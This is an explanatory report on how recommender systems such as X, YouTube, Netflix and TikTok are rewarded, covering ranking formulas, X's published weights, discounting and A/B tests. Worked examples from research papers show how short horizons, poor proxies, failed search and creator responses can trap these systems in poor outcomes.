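# Reward schedules in recommender systems and short-term optimisation traps

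## What is a recommender system rewarded for?

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show each user from a collection too large for anyone to look through, and puts them in order. The items may be posts, films, songs, products or news stories. Recommender systems fill the home pages of YouTube and Netflix and the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X. Most of them learn from their users' behaviour. Engineers decide which behaviour counts as success, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system to increase this measure of success, called the reward.

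Platforms care about what happens over months, such as whether people keep coming back, but most of what they can count (a click, a like, ten minutes of watching) happens soon after the recommendation. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) warns that these short-term measures may not fully capture long-term satisfaction.

### One request, step by step

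Large recommender systems tend to share a layout. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a paper on YouTube's recommender, divides the work into candidate generation, prediction of user behaviour, ranking and re-ranking. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so its "For You" feed is a convenient example.

When someone opens the feed, X's servers look up whom that person follows and what they recently liked, replied to or shared. The next step is candidate generation, in which one service supplies recent posts from followed accounts and another searches the rest of the platform for posts that match the person's history (X, 2026). *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which examined the code X released in 2025, found that this step gathers about 1,700 posts. Filters drop duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already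 seen and posts from blocked accounts.

A neural network then estimates, for every remaining post, the probability of fifteen separate reactions. Among them are liking it, replying, reposting, lingering on it, following its author, blocking its author and reporting it. A simple formula turns these probabilities into one number, the ranking score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of reaction i and wᵢ is its weight. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. X then re-ranks the posts, lowering the scores of those whose authors already appear, so that one prolific account does not fill the screen. The system sorts the posts, keeps the top ones, checks them again for spam and violence, and mixes in advertisements. Facebook's system is similar but has more components. Meta reports using more than 100 prediction models for its Feed, one of which estimates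 whether a user would call a post "worth your time" in a survey.

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) treats the predictions as a forecast of what users will do and the weights as the platform's judgment of what each reaction is worth. In the 2023 version of X's algorithm, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so at the same predicted probability, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In the weights that X published in August 2026, a reply has a weight of 5.0. A change like that reorders feeds even if users behave as before.

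A hypothetical video service is choosing between two videos for its top spot. Video A is a short clip with a catchy title. Video B is a long documentary that fewer people click on, but those who do click watch for much longer. The service gives 10 points for a click and some number of points for each minute watched.

| | Chance of a click | Expected minutes watched | Score at 0.5 points a minute | Score at 1 point a minute |
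|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.30 | 1.5 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Video B | 0.10 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

The minutes are averages over everyone offered the video, including those who never click. The two videos tie when a minute is worth 0.8 points. The clip ranks first at lower values and the documentary at higher ones. Neither score measures whether the viewer will return next week.

### The decision problem

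Researchers account for a recommendation's later effects using reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of a series of actions. Time runs in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, where a step may be a page load, a visit or a day. At each step the user is in a state sₜ, which includes everything about their history and situation that affects what they will do next. The system takes an action aₜ, the recommendation, and the user's response determines a numerical reward rₜ. The user then moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ with probability P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

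The recommendation appears in that last expression because it can change the user. Someone who has just enjoyed a first documentary may respond differently to the next recommendation than someone who has just regretted a click. In Wu and colleagues' YouTube version, the state also includes the candidate videos, and the action is an ordering of all of them.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the system chooses an action in each state. What a policy earns over time is its return:

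G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

With γ = 0, every term after the first vanishes, so the best policy is myopic. It takes the largest immediate reward and ignores any effect on later behaviour. With γ near 1, later rewards count almost in full. Small changes in γ can have a large effect. A reward thirty steps away keeps about 4% of its value at γ = 0.9 and about 74% at γ = 0.99.

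This rule can reverse the ranking of the two videos again. At 0.5 points a minute, the clip leads by 3.75 to 3.0. Suppose that a visit tomorrow is worth 20 points, and that 60% of viewers return after the clip and 66% after the documentary. Looking one day ahead, the clip earns 3.75 + 12γ and the documentary 3.0 + 13.2γ, so the documentary overtakes the clip once γ exceeds 0.625. In practice, engineers have to estimate the return rates. A gap of six percentage points from one recommendation would be enormous, and most of the difficulty lies in estimating much smaller gaps.

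Sorting by a weighted score like X's amounts to a myopic policy. If the reward for a post is the sum of the weights of whatever the user does with it, its expected value is Σ wᵢpᵢ, which is the ranking score and has no term for later steps. This equivalence assumes that a user's response to one post does not depend on the others around it. X builds the same assumption into its neural network, which scores each post without reference to the other candidates. Longer-run aims can still affect the ranking indirectly, since engineers may prefer one set of weights because it brought more people back in a test.

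### The reward schedule

The symbols r and γ leave many choices unstated. A reward schedule is the full rule for rewarding a recommender, and its designer must decide which events count, how much weight each event gets, when to credit it and over what horizon.

Crediting means choosing which recommendation gets the reward for an event. If a viewer watches three recommended videos by the same creator and subscribes after the last, the reward for the subscription could go to the third recommendation or to the first, which introduced the viewer to the creator. The horizon is how long after a recommendation events still count. Designers can set a cut-off, say seven days, or use the discount factor γ to give later events gradually less weight.

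In this report, "reward schedule" means the whole rule that determines a recommender's reward. The recommender is the learner, and its users' behaviour supplies the reward. Psychologists use "schedule" more narrowly. A schedule of reinforcement sets when the learner, an animal or a person, receives a reward, such as after every tenth lever press or at unpredictable moments.

A linear reward is a weighted sum of observed behaviours such as clicks, watch time and shares. A learned reward is the output of a model that predicts something harder to observe, such as how a user would answer a satisfaction survey or whether they will return to the service later.

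### Training reward, ranking score and launch metric

"What the algorithm optimises" can refer to the reward used in training, which shapes what the system learns; the ranking score, which sorts items when a request arrives; or the launch metric, which a company uses to decide whether a new version replaces the old one. The three can differ within a single product, and each can be linear or learned.

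Wu and colleagues trained their YouTube ranker on a reward for users' satisfaction with the videos they watched, summed over later steps with discounting. The ranker orders videos by a separate score, which multiplies the chance that a user clicks on a video rather than leaving the page by the "lift", the extra future reward the model expects from a click compared with the user leaving. Leaving also has a value, because a person who abandons one page may come back through another. Small neural networks learn to estimate both the click probability and the lift. To decide whether to launch, the team compared the new ranker with the existing formula on a metric of long-term cumulative satisfaction. The first version gained 0.21%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04% to 0.38%.

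*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker that Netflix built on a large language model. Separate reward models assign higher values to past engagements that encourage members to return or to explore more of the catalogue. These values determine how much weight each example gets in the ranker's training. When a member opens the service, the ranker scores the titles directly.

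X's published scoring formula applies its weights after the neural network has predicted users' reactions, when the system combines those predictions. An engineer at X could therefore change a weight and alter the feed without retraining the network, whereas a change to Netflix's reward models takes effect only through further training. Anyone trying to trace a bad outcome to "the reward" needs to know whether the system applies it during training or when combining predictions.

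Facebook's survey prediction is a mixed case because it is a learned estimate that Facebook combines with predictions of comments, shares and viewing time in a larger score. For launch metrics, a company can likewise use a plain count, such as the number of people active each day, or a surrogate index, which predicts a long-run outcome from several short-run measures.

### A/B tests and the trouble with retention

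Companies usually measure the launch metric in an A/B test, where they assign users at random to the old or the new version and compare outcomes. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be noise must come from the change.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes industry practice, based on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. Experiments typically last between three days and three months, and industry surveys put the usual length at one to three weeks. The participants all agreed that their companies care most about longer-term results but cannot run tests long enough to observe them. The companies instead run short tests and extrapolate from the results.

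The effects they look for are often tiny. Li and colleagues tested their ranker on about 10% of Netflix's traffic for four weeks and found a statistically significant gain of 0.006% on the company's core metric. At TikTok, the *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) reports that a new way of finding candidates raised engagement with the category of content it was built for by over 4%, and general engagement by 0.0111%.

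A platform's north-star metric is the long-run outcome it says it wants, often retention, which is whether or how often users return over a stated period. Retention does not always mean that users benefit, since people also return to things they regret. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) argues that engagement alone cannot establish that recommendations serve users' long-term preferences, and proposes surveys of regret as a check. Still, retention is closer than clicks to what most platforms want, and rewarding the system for it directly seems natural.

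Rewarding a recommender system for retention is hard to do well. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), which reports work at Pinterest, describes retention labels as sparse, noisy, delayed and hard to attribute to particular recommendations. If a user scrolls past 200 posts a day, the system makes about 12,000 recommendations to them in two months, but a two-month retention label records only whether they stayed. A new job or a broken phone may affect that outcome more than anything in the feed. By the time the label is available, the stock of items has changed and engineers have probably replaced the model.

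Attribution would be difficult even with plentiful data. A recommendation's value can depend on later decisions. For example, introducing someone to a podcast may be valuable only if the system suggests later episodes at the right moments. Heavy users also both click more and return more, partly because they have more free time, and a naive model will attribute the returns to the clicks.

A/B tests avoid that last problem but not the delay. On social media, a ranking change can take around a month to produce half its eventual effect on daily active users, according to the participants Sigerson and colleagues brought together, and many tests have ended by then.

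Designers therefore use proxies, quantities they can measure early, in place of the north-star metric. The Pinterest team rewards its system for events slightly later in the same run of activity, which are more frequent than retention labels and arrive sooner. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), also from Pinterest, uses people's returns to items they have saved as a proxy. Netflix's reward models are also proxies, learned from historical data because the long-term metrics are too noisy and arrive too late to train on.

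## What is a short-term trap, and how does a reward create one?

A short-term trap is a state in which a recommender scores well on its immediate reward but does worse in the long run than it could, and further optimisation of the same kind either changes nothing or makes the problem worse. A half-trained model also does worse than it could, but it is not in a trap, because more training improves it.

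Only some such states are local optima, though people often use the term for all of them. A local optimum is a policy that earns more long-run reward than any similar policy but less than some very different one. An optimiser that makes only small improvements can get stuck there. If the reward measures the wrong thing, however, the system may already have the policy that maximises it, and a better search method will not help. Four causes produce similar symptoms but need different remedies.

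| Cause | What goes wrong | What would free the system |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | The reward leaves out later effects, and the system finds the true best policy for that reward | Counting later rewards |
| Poor proxy | The reward departs from what users value, now as well as later | A measure closer to what users value |
| Failed search | The reward is right, but the system never finds the better policy | Exploration, or trying a change for several steps in a row |
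| Poor equilibrium | Creators or users adapt to the system until the whole platform settles in a bad state | Planning for their response, and changing many things at once |

### A horizon that is too short

The choice between the clip and the documentary was a mild case of a short horizon. Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025) give a more severe one in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*. A service recommends one category of content at a time to a user who belongs to one of two equally common types. The service knows how often each type likes each category, but not which type the user is. If the user likes a recommendation, the service earns a reward of 1 and the session continues; otherwise it earns nothing and the user leaves.

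| | Chance that type 1 likes it | Chance that type 2 likes it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.525 |
| Category 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

A myopic service picks category 2, which users like more often on average. If the user likes it, the service learns almost nothing, because both types like category 2 about equally often. Its estimated probability that the user is type 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.506, which makes category 1 look slightly worse. So it shows category 2 for the rest of the session.

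To value a policy that always shows the same category, take a user who likes that category with probability p each time. The user gives a first like with probability p, a second with probability p² (having liked both items), and so on. The expected number of likes is a geometric series:

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

Averaging over the two types gives the value of each policy:

Always category 2: ½ × 0.79/0.21 + ½ × 0.81/0.19 = ½ × 3.76 + ½ × 4.26 ≈ 4.01

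Always category 1: ½ × 0.95/0.05 + ½ × 0.10/0.90 = ½ × 19 + ½ × 0.11 ≈ 9.56

Keinan and Ben-Porat print the second figure as 9.55 and report that always showing category 1 is the best policy. This is because the expected number of likes, p/(1 − p), rises steeply as the chance of a like, p, approaches 1. For a type 1 user, raising p from 0.79 to 0.95 multiplies the expected number of likes by five.

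Category 1 overtakes category 2 only at the ninth recommendation. After eight, category 2 still leads by 3.33 likes to 3.25. Discounting also favours category 2 unless γ is high enough, since always showing category 1 beats always showing category 2 only when γ exceeds about 0.85. An engineer who set γ at 0.8, believing this to be far-sighted, would still end up with the worse policy.

"Worse" here means fewer likes on average. The "better" policy drives away nine in ten type 2 users after a single recommendation. Type 2 users give only 0.11 likes each on average under this policy, compared with 4.26 under category 2, but the overall average is still higher because type 1 users gain so much. A company that wanted as many people as possible to find at least one thing they liked would choose category 2, which achieves this for 80% of users, compared with 52.5% under the "better" policy. Lengthening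 the horizon does not settle which users' long-term outcomes should count. If the service could recognise each user's type, the conflict would disappear, because it could give each type its favourite category and earn an average of ½ × 19 + ½ × 4.26 ≈ 11.6 likes per user.

A far-sighted policy can outperform a myopic one by any factor. To prove this, Keinan and Ben-Porat choose a number d and suppose that type 1 users like category 1 with probability 8d/(1 + 8d), that type 2 users never like it, and that both types like category 2 with probability 0.8. The average chance of a like for category 1 is then below one half, so the myopic policy shows category 2 and earns 0.8/0.2 = 4. Always showing category 1 earns ½ × 8d = 4d, which is d times as much. With d = 10, type 1 users like category 1 about 98.8% of the time, and always showing it earns 40, while the myopic policy earns 4.

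Much of this depends on the rule that one dislike ends the session. If users put up with an occasional bad recommendation, the service could try category 1 once, learn a great deal from the reaction, and switch to category 2 for those who disliked it. Keinan and Ben-Porat leave that version to future work. Their example shows that a short horizon can lead to much worse results, but not how often real platforms are in this position.

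### A proxy that leaves out what users value

A longer horizon helps only if the reward measures the right thing. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes a platform that maximises engagement over an unlimited future and still serves its users badly.

On each visit the platform shows two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have the same positive average value, V, for everyone. Niche items are worth (1 − p)/p to a small fraction p of users, the fans, and −1 to everyone else, so their average value across all users is zero. If 1% of users are fans, a niche item is worth 99 to each of them. Every item's value also varies randomly between occasions, and users choose whichever option is worth most to them at the time. The platform knows all these numbers but does not know who the fans are. It can find out only by showing niche items and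 watching what users choose.

Engagement measures whether the user picked something, not how much they enjoyed it. With V = 1, two popular items get a pick on 84.5% of visits. Replacing one of them with a niche item lowers this to 75.5% for a user who is not a fan of it and raises it to nearly 100% for a fan. Because the rate cannot exceed 100%, even a fan who is delighted on every visit adds at most 15.5 percentage points of engagement. At γ = 0.99, finding a fan adds at most about 15.5 picks over the whole future, while testing a non-fan once loses about 0.09. If fewer than about one user in 175 is a fan, even a single test loses more engagement on average than it can gain.

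Besbes and colleagues prove that, for any γ below 1, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item if fans are rare enough. They compare it with a policy that starts by showing one popular and one niche item, then switches to two popular items once the user's choices suggest they are less likely to be a fan than first assumed. The changes below are relative to the engagement-maximising policy, with V = 1 and very rare fans.

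| Discount factor γ | Change in engagement | Change in user value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform can therefore serve users much better and lose almost no engagement. But the loss never quite reaches zero, so a system that strictly maximises engagement will not make this change.

The size of the gain depends on a strong assumption that as fans become rarer, each of them values niche items more, so their total contribution stays at about one unit of value per visit, averaged over all users. If enjoyment of a niche item were capped, that contribution would shrink towards zero as fans became rarer, and ignoring them would lose little value. Besbes and colleagues also ran simulations with a smoother spread of tastes, in which the platform did not know the distribution in advance. There,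 engagement and value conflicted only when few users liked niche content. The two slots also matter, because the popular item keeps most visitors engaged while the platform tests the other.

In this model, the supply of both kinds of item is unlimited, so the majority's tastes do not drive niche creators out of business. Niche items are always available, but the platform has no reason to show them. It could escape the trap by rewarding some measure of how much people value what they choose, or by exploring more than engagement alone would justify.

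### A learner that never finds the better policy

Even with the right reward and the right horizon, a system can fail to find a better policy, because it learns mainly from the recommendations it has already made. The simplest case is a greedy learner, which always shows the item with the highest share of likes so far. Suppose that 50% of users like one video and 30% like another, and that the learner tries each of them once. With probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, the better video gets a dislike and the worse one a like. The better video's share of likes is then zero and the worse one's will always be above zero, so the learner never shows the better video again.

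Real recommenders use what they learn about one item to predict responses to others. This can keep them out of the trap, and Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out when it does in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. The danger is a decoy, their term for a mistaken model of users' responses that predicts one option correctly but wrongly ranks it first. A learner that adopts this model shows only that option, and the results always match its predictions, so more data of the same kind never exposes the mistake. Slivkins and colleagues prove that if a decoy exists, a greedy learner with one initial trial of each option has some chance of choosing the decoy's top-ranked option forever, and that if none exists, the greedy learner eventually does well.

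A greedy learner, which always shows the item that currently scores best, can get stuck, though the chance may be very small. It succeeds without deliberate exploration if users' responses depend on their characteristics in a simple linear way and those characteristics are diverse enough. Under the looser assumption that similar users respond similarly to similar items, it fails in almost all cases. Where greedy learning fails, the recommender can escape the trap by exploring, which means occasionally showing items that do not currently score best. The drawback falls on the users who receive those items, while most of the benefit goes to later users.

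Of the four causes, only failed search produces a local optimum in the strict sense, where every small change makes things worse. The greedy learner's mistake is a borderline case, because showing the better video slightly more often would raise the true reward, but the learner lacks the data to detect this. DeWeese and Qu (2026) give an example of a strict local optimum in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*.

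Their abstract example translates easily to a video feed. Each user has a habit of watching either clips or documentaries. Recommending the kind they are not used to lowers their satisfaction by 2 units and switches their habit. Recommending clips to a clip-watcher lowers satisfaction by 1, because clips are a little unsatisfying, and recommending documentaries to a documentary-watcher doesn't lower it at all. The system cannot tell the two groups apart, so it chooses a single probability θ of recommending a documentary to each user. At the start, 60% of users are clip-watchers, and γ is 0.8.

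If the system always shows clips, the total penalty is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 for a clip-watcher and 2 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 for a documentary-watcher, and the average is 5.4. If it always shows documentaries, clip-watchers incur a penalty of 2 once, documentary-watchers incur none, and the average is 1.2, so documentaries are clearly better. But suppose the system currently shows only clips and tries one documentary on a clip-watcher. The documentary adds a penalty of 2, and the return to clips adds another 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, for a total of 6.8 instead of 5. With two or three documentaries in a row, the total is still above 5. It takes four in a row to bring the total below 5, to about 4.5.

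Policy gradient methods, a standard family of reinforcement learning algorithms, repeatedly estimate which small change to the policy would help most and then make it. Raising θ slightly from zero produces isolated documentaries and almost never four in a row, so the method estimates that the change would reduce the reward and leaves θ at zero. The average loss in reward keeps growing until θ reaches about 0.32, then starts to shrink.

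The trap depends on the system being unable to tell the two groups apart. If it could, it would first learn to keep showing documentaries to people who already watch them, and converting the others would then be rewarded immediately. Policy gradient methods reach the best policy when there are no such limits on what the system can distinguish and the starting states are varied enough. But recommenders never observe everything relevant about a user, so some limit is normal. To avoid the trap, DeWeese and Qu pick a rule at random and keep to it for k steps before judging it. They prove that the result approaches the best fixed rule exponentially fast as k grows.

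### A platform that settles in a poor equilibrium

The discussion so far has assumed that users have fixed tastes or simple habits and that creators do not react at all. On a real platform, people respond to what the system promotes. The commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that creators learn from ranking which posts spread, and that this gradually changes what is available for anyone to see. Experiments that measure only whether a feed changes its readers' beliefs would miss this effect.

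Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, describe a problem that repeated retraining can cause when a company's model influences the data it is trained on. They call a model stable if it is the best one for the data its own use produces, and optimal if no other model would do better once people had responded to that other model. Retraining can settle only on a stable model, which may not be optimal.

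Suppose a platform fills its top slot with either clips or documentaries, and creators make more of whichever it promotes. While clips hold the slot, a clip scores 5 points and a documentary 3, because few people are making good documentaries. After documentaries have held it for some months, a documentary scores 7 and a clip 4. Each time a platform that starts with clips retrains, it will find that clips are best. Its data are accurate, but it scores 2 points less per recommendation than it would after a sustained switch to documentaries. This resembles a local optimum, because a brief or partial switch loses points and only a large, sustained one gains them. A general review, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), notes that repeated retraining may also never settle. It lists methods that aim for the optimal model directly by estimating how people will respond to a change.

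#### Providers who leave

Mladenov, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Long-term Social Welfare in Recommender Systems*, apply the idea to content providers who need an audience to survive. In their example, six users and three providers are spread along a line representing a range of topics. The system matches each user to one provider in every period, and the user's reward is 2 minus the distance between them. A provider with fewer than two users in a period leaves for good. Users 3 and 5 are each almost midway between two providers and prefer one by a small margin, 2ε.

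| | Provider A | Provider B | Provider C | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, first period | Users 1, 2, 3 | Users 4, 5 | User 6 | 10 + 2ε |
| Myopic, every later period | Users 1, 2, 3 | Users 4, 5, 6 | Gone | 8 + 2ε |
| Best policy, every period | Users 1, 2 | Users 3, 4 | Users 5, 6 | 10 − 2ε |

The myopic policy gives each user their favourite provider. Provider C then has only one user and leaves, and user 6 is left with a provider so distant that the reward is zero. The best policy sends user 5 to provider C so that it stays, and sends user 3 to provider B to replace user 5. With ε = 0.05, users 3 and 5 each lose 0.1 per period, while user 6 keeps a reward of 2. The best policy has the higher total reward by the end of the second period.

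To find this solution, the system has to take into account how one person's recommendations affect what remains available to others. Optimising for each user separately, even over a longer horizon, would not find it, because users 3 and 5 get nothing back for their sacrifice, now or later, and the whole benefit goes to user 6.

The poor outcome also resembles a local optimum. If provider C came back and received only user 6, it would be one user short and would leave again. Sending it user 5 as well would keep provider C but leave provider B with only user 4. The best arrangement requires moving three users at once.

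Mladenov and colleagues solve the problem by choosing all the matches together, maximising users' total reward while ensuring that every provider in use gets enough traffic to survive. In simulations where some topics were much more popular than others, an average of 42.0 providers survived, against 34.4 under myopic matching. Users were better off on average, though some of those whom myopic matching served best lost out.

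Mladenov and colleagues assume that the system has exact information about what users want and what providers offer, that each provider needs a fixed minimum audience, and that providers do not change their content in response. Without a minimum audience, myopic matching would be the best policy. If new providers quickly replaced those that left, the damage would be temporary. They acknowledge that their model omits arrivals, changing interests and strategic behaviour, among other factors.

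However, a platform can lose niche content without being in a short-term trap. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) study an advertising-funded platform that plans for creators' responses from the outset. Its best policy subsidises creators by showing viewers some content that is not worth their attention, to encourage its makers to put in more effort. But the subsidies stop at what Chen and colleagues call an attention cliff. Creators below a certain level of ability get no exposure, and those just above it get a substantial amount. A category with a small audience may disappear because keeping it alive costs the platform more than it brings in. The platform is then doing as well as it can by its own measure, although viewers might prefer a different outcome.

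#### Creators who compete with clickbait

In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), creators stay on the platform and change what they make. Each creator decides how much quality, q, and how much clickbait, b, to put into a single post. A user then arrives, and the platform recommends the post with the highest engagement score among those the user would be willing to read. The creator of that post receives 1, and every creator pays for the effort they made. In the simplest version:

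engagement = q + b

user's benefit = q − b/t + α

creator's cost = q + κb

Here t is the user's tolerance for clickbait, α is the benefit of a post with neither quality nor clickbait, and κ, which is less than 1, is the cost of clickbait relative to quality. Users read a post only if its benefit to them is at least zero.

Suppose that clickbait takes no effort to add (κ = 0) and that t and α are both 1. A post with quality 0.5 and no clickbait has an engagement score of 0.5 and gives the user a benefit of 1.5. Its creator can add 1.5 units of clickbait, which raises the score to 2 and lowers the benefit to zero, and the user will still read it. A rival would need 2 units of effort to reach the same score through quality alone, but the prize is worth only 1. Every serious competitor therefore adds as much clickbait as users will accept, and users get no benefit. If the platform recommended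 posts at random, creators would have no reason to make any effort, but users would still get a benefit of α = 1 from each post, so ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than not ranking.

Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds whenever all users are alike and α is positive. If α is zero or negative, users get nothing under either system. With two types of user, ranking by engagement can be better or worse than random, depending on how much their tolerances differ.

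Ranking by engagement can sometimes produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. This can happen when users' tolerances vary widely, because each creator then aims at a narrow group and has little reason to work on quality. If users are all alike, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. But with identical users, making clickbait harder to produce lowers the average quality of what people read, because creators keep using clickbait and have less effort left for quality.

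The model implies that clickbait and quality are positively correlated, since a post needs some quality to make its clickbait tolerable. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on survey data about tweets, using how angry the author seemed as a measure of clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but small, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed. Likes are also a form of engagement, so this is weak evidence for the model.

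Another weakness is that users in the model know how good a post is before they read it, whereas real clickbait works largely by misleading people about what they will get. Users who could be fooled might read posts that leave them worse off than reading nothing, but the model rules this out.

Ranking posts by quality would free this platform from the trap, because clickbait would no longer bring creators any traffic. Platforms cannot observe quality directly, so Immorlica and colleagues suggest estimating it from occasional user feedback. Exploration would not free the platform, because it already knows the engagement score of every post.

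## How do linear rewards work, and where do they fail?

In the clickbait model, the engagement score was a plain sum of quality and clickbait. Real platforms often use sums too, with more terms. Written out, a linear reward is:

r = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … = Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value the system observed, such as the minutes watched, or 1 for a share and 0 for no share, and wᵢ is the number of points per unit. X's ranking score uses a predicted probability in place of the observed value. At 0.5 points a minute and 2 points a share, someone who watches for three minutes and then shares the video produces a reward of 0.5 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 3.5.

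Only the ratios between weights affect which policy is best, because doubling every weight simply doubles every reward. The weights therefore act as exchange rates. In this example, a share is worth four minutes of watching for every user, whatever else that user did. Linear rewards are attractive because anyone at the company can read the rates, argue about them and change one.

### Setting the weights

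Engineers can choose the weights by hand and adjust them after A/B tests. According to *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a guide to the code that Twitter released in 2023, Twitter started with weights that made each reaction contribute about equally to the score, then adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. If users like one post in 50 and reply to one in 1,000, a reply must weigh 20 times as much as a like to contribute equally, because replies are rarer, whether or not they matter more.

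Another way to set the weights is to look at what users do later. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes BatchRL-MTF, a system that Tencent built for a short-video service. Its reward is a weighted sum of play time, the share of the video played, and interactions such as likes, shares and comments. The team set the weights by analysing how these behaviours related to the time users later spent in the app. Using this fixed-weight reward, the system then learned a policy that varies the weights in the ranking score from user to user.

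Zhang and colleagues also tested raising some of the reward weights. They ran the versions on the live service for a month against a baseline that used the same ranking weights for everybody.

| Reward used in training | Change in time spent in the app | Change in share of plays with a positive interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | +2.216% | +9.118% |
| More weight on play time | +2.254% | +8.877% |
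| More weight on share of video played | +1.996% | +9.464% |
| More weight on interactions | +2.550% | +9.651% |

Extra weight on play time barely increased time in the app, and interactions fell relative to the original weights. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this weighting leads the system to recommend longer videos to collect more minutes, while extra weight on completion leads it to recommend shorter ones. Extra weight on interactions did best on both measures. It produced more app time than the original weights, even though those came from an analysis of later app time. The significance tests compare each version with the baseline, not with the other versions, so the smallest differences may be noise.

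Companies can also automate the search for weights. Trying five values for each of the twelve weights in Tencent's ranking score would mean testing about 244 million combinations, which is far too many. Bayesian optimisation, which produced the baseline above, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting to try. Pinterest tunes its ranking weights with a search tool called HyperOPT, aiming to improve retention-related metrics without changing immediate engagement. This kind of search misses any effects that appear after the period its target metric covers. YouTube has gone further and replaced a hand-built formula with a trained ranker.

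### The weights X has published

In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. X's May 2026 release gave the formula without the weights. X published the weights on 13 August, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports, and Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) reproduces them from the code. The last column below divides each weight by the weight of a like.

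| Predicted reaction | Weight, August 2026 | In likes |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20.0 | 40 |
| Replies, quotes, or shares by direct message | 5.0 each | 10 |
| Follows the author | 4.0 | 8 |
| Shares through the app's share button | 2.0 | 4 |
| Reposts | 1.0 | 2 |
| Likes | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clicks on the post | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Opens a link | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | 0.008 |
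| Blocks the author | −31.2 | −62.4 |
| Marks as "not interested" | −43.2 | −86.4 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 | −117.6 |
| Reports the post | −234.0 | −468 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, explains that the weights apply to predicted probabilities, not to reactions a post has already received. Many people missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 100,000 chance of reporting it, the predicted like adds 0.025 to the score and the predicted report subtracts about 0.002. The chance of a report would have to reach roughly 1 in 9,400 to cancel the like.

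If the predictions are accurate, the ratio means that the formula gives one extra expected report, across the whole audience, as much weight as 468 extra expected likes. It is harder to tell whether X's engineers intend that rate because, according to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both how much X values a reaction and how often it happens. Copying a link scores 20 partly because few people do it. Weights that reflected only value would not need this adjustment, since a rare reaction's low probability would already limit its influence.

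Publication also does not prove that X's servers use these values, as several Slashdot readers objected.

### What a sum leaves out

X predicts each viewer's actions individually but mostly applies the same weights to those predictions. The standard weight for a predicted reply is 5 points, whether the viewer tends to reply to friends or to pick fights. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that the feed departs from users' stated values, and Stanford HAI's *Your For You algorithm disagrees with you* points to the heavy weight on engagement, especially replies. The one exception to the standard weight is that a predicted reply to an original post counts 20 points when the viewer and the poster follow each other.

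Tencent's experiment gives a rough idea of how much engagement a uniform rate loses. A version with personalised ranking weights, still chosen for their immediate results, raised time in the app by 0.376% and interactions by 0.402% over a baseline that used the same weights for everyone. The two versions also used different search methods, so personalisation may not account for the whole gain.

A sum also has no diminishing returns. At 0.004 points a second, 125 seconds of predicted viewing count as much as a like predicted with certainty, and 1,250 seconds count as much as ten. The twentieth minute adds as much to the score as the first, although by then the viewer's enjoyment has probably levelled off or turned into regret. The same problem arises with repeated posts by one author, which is why X multiplies the second post's score by 0.625, the third's by about 0.44, and later ones by less,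 down to a minimum of 0.25.

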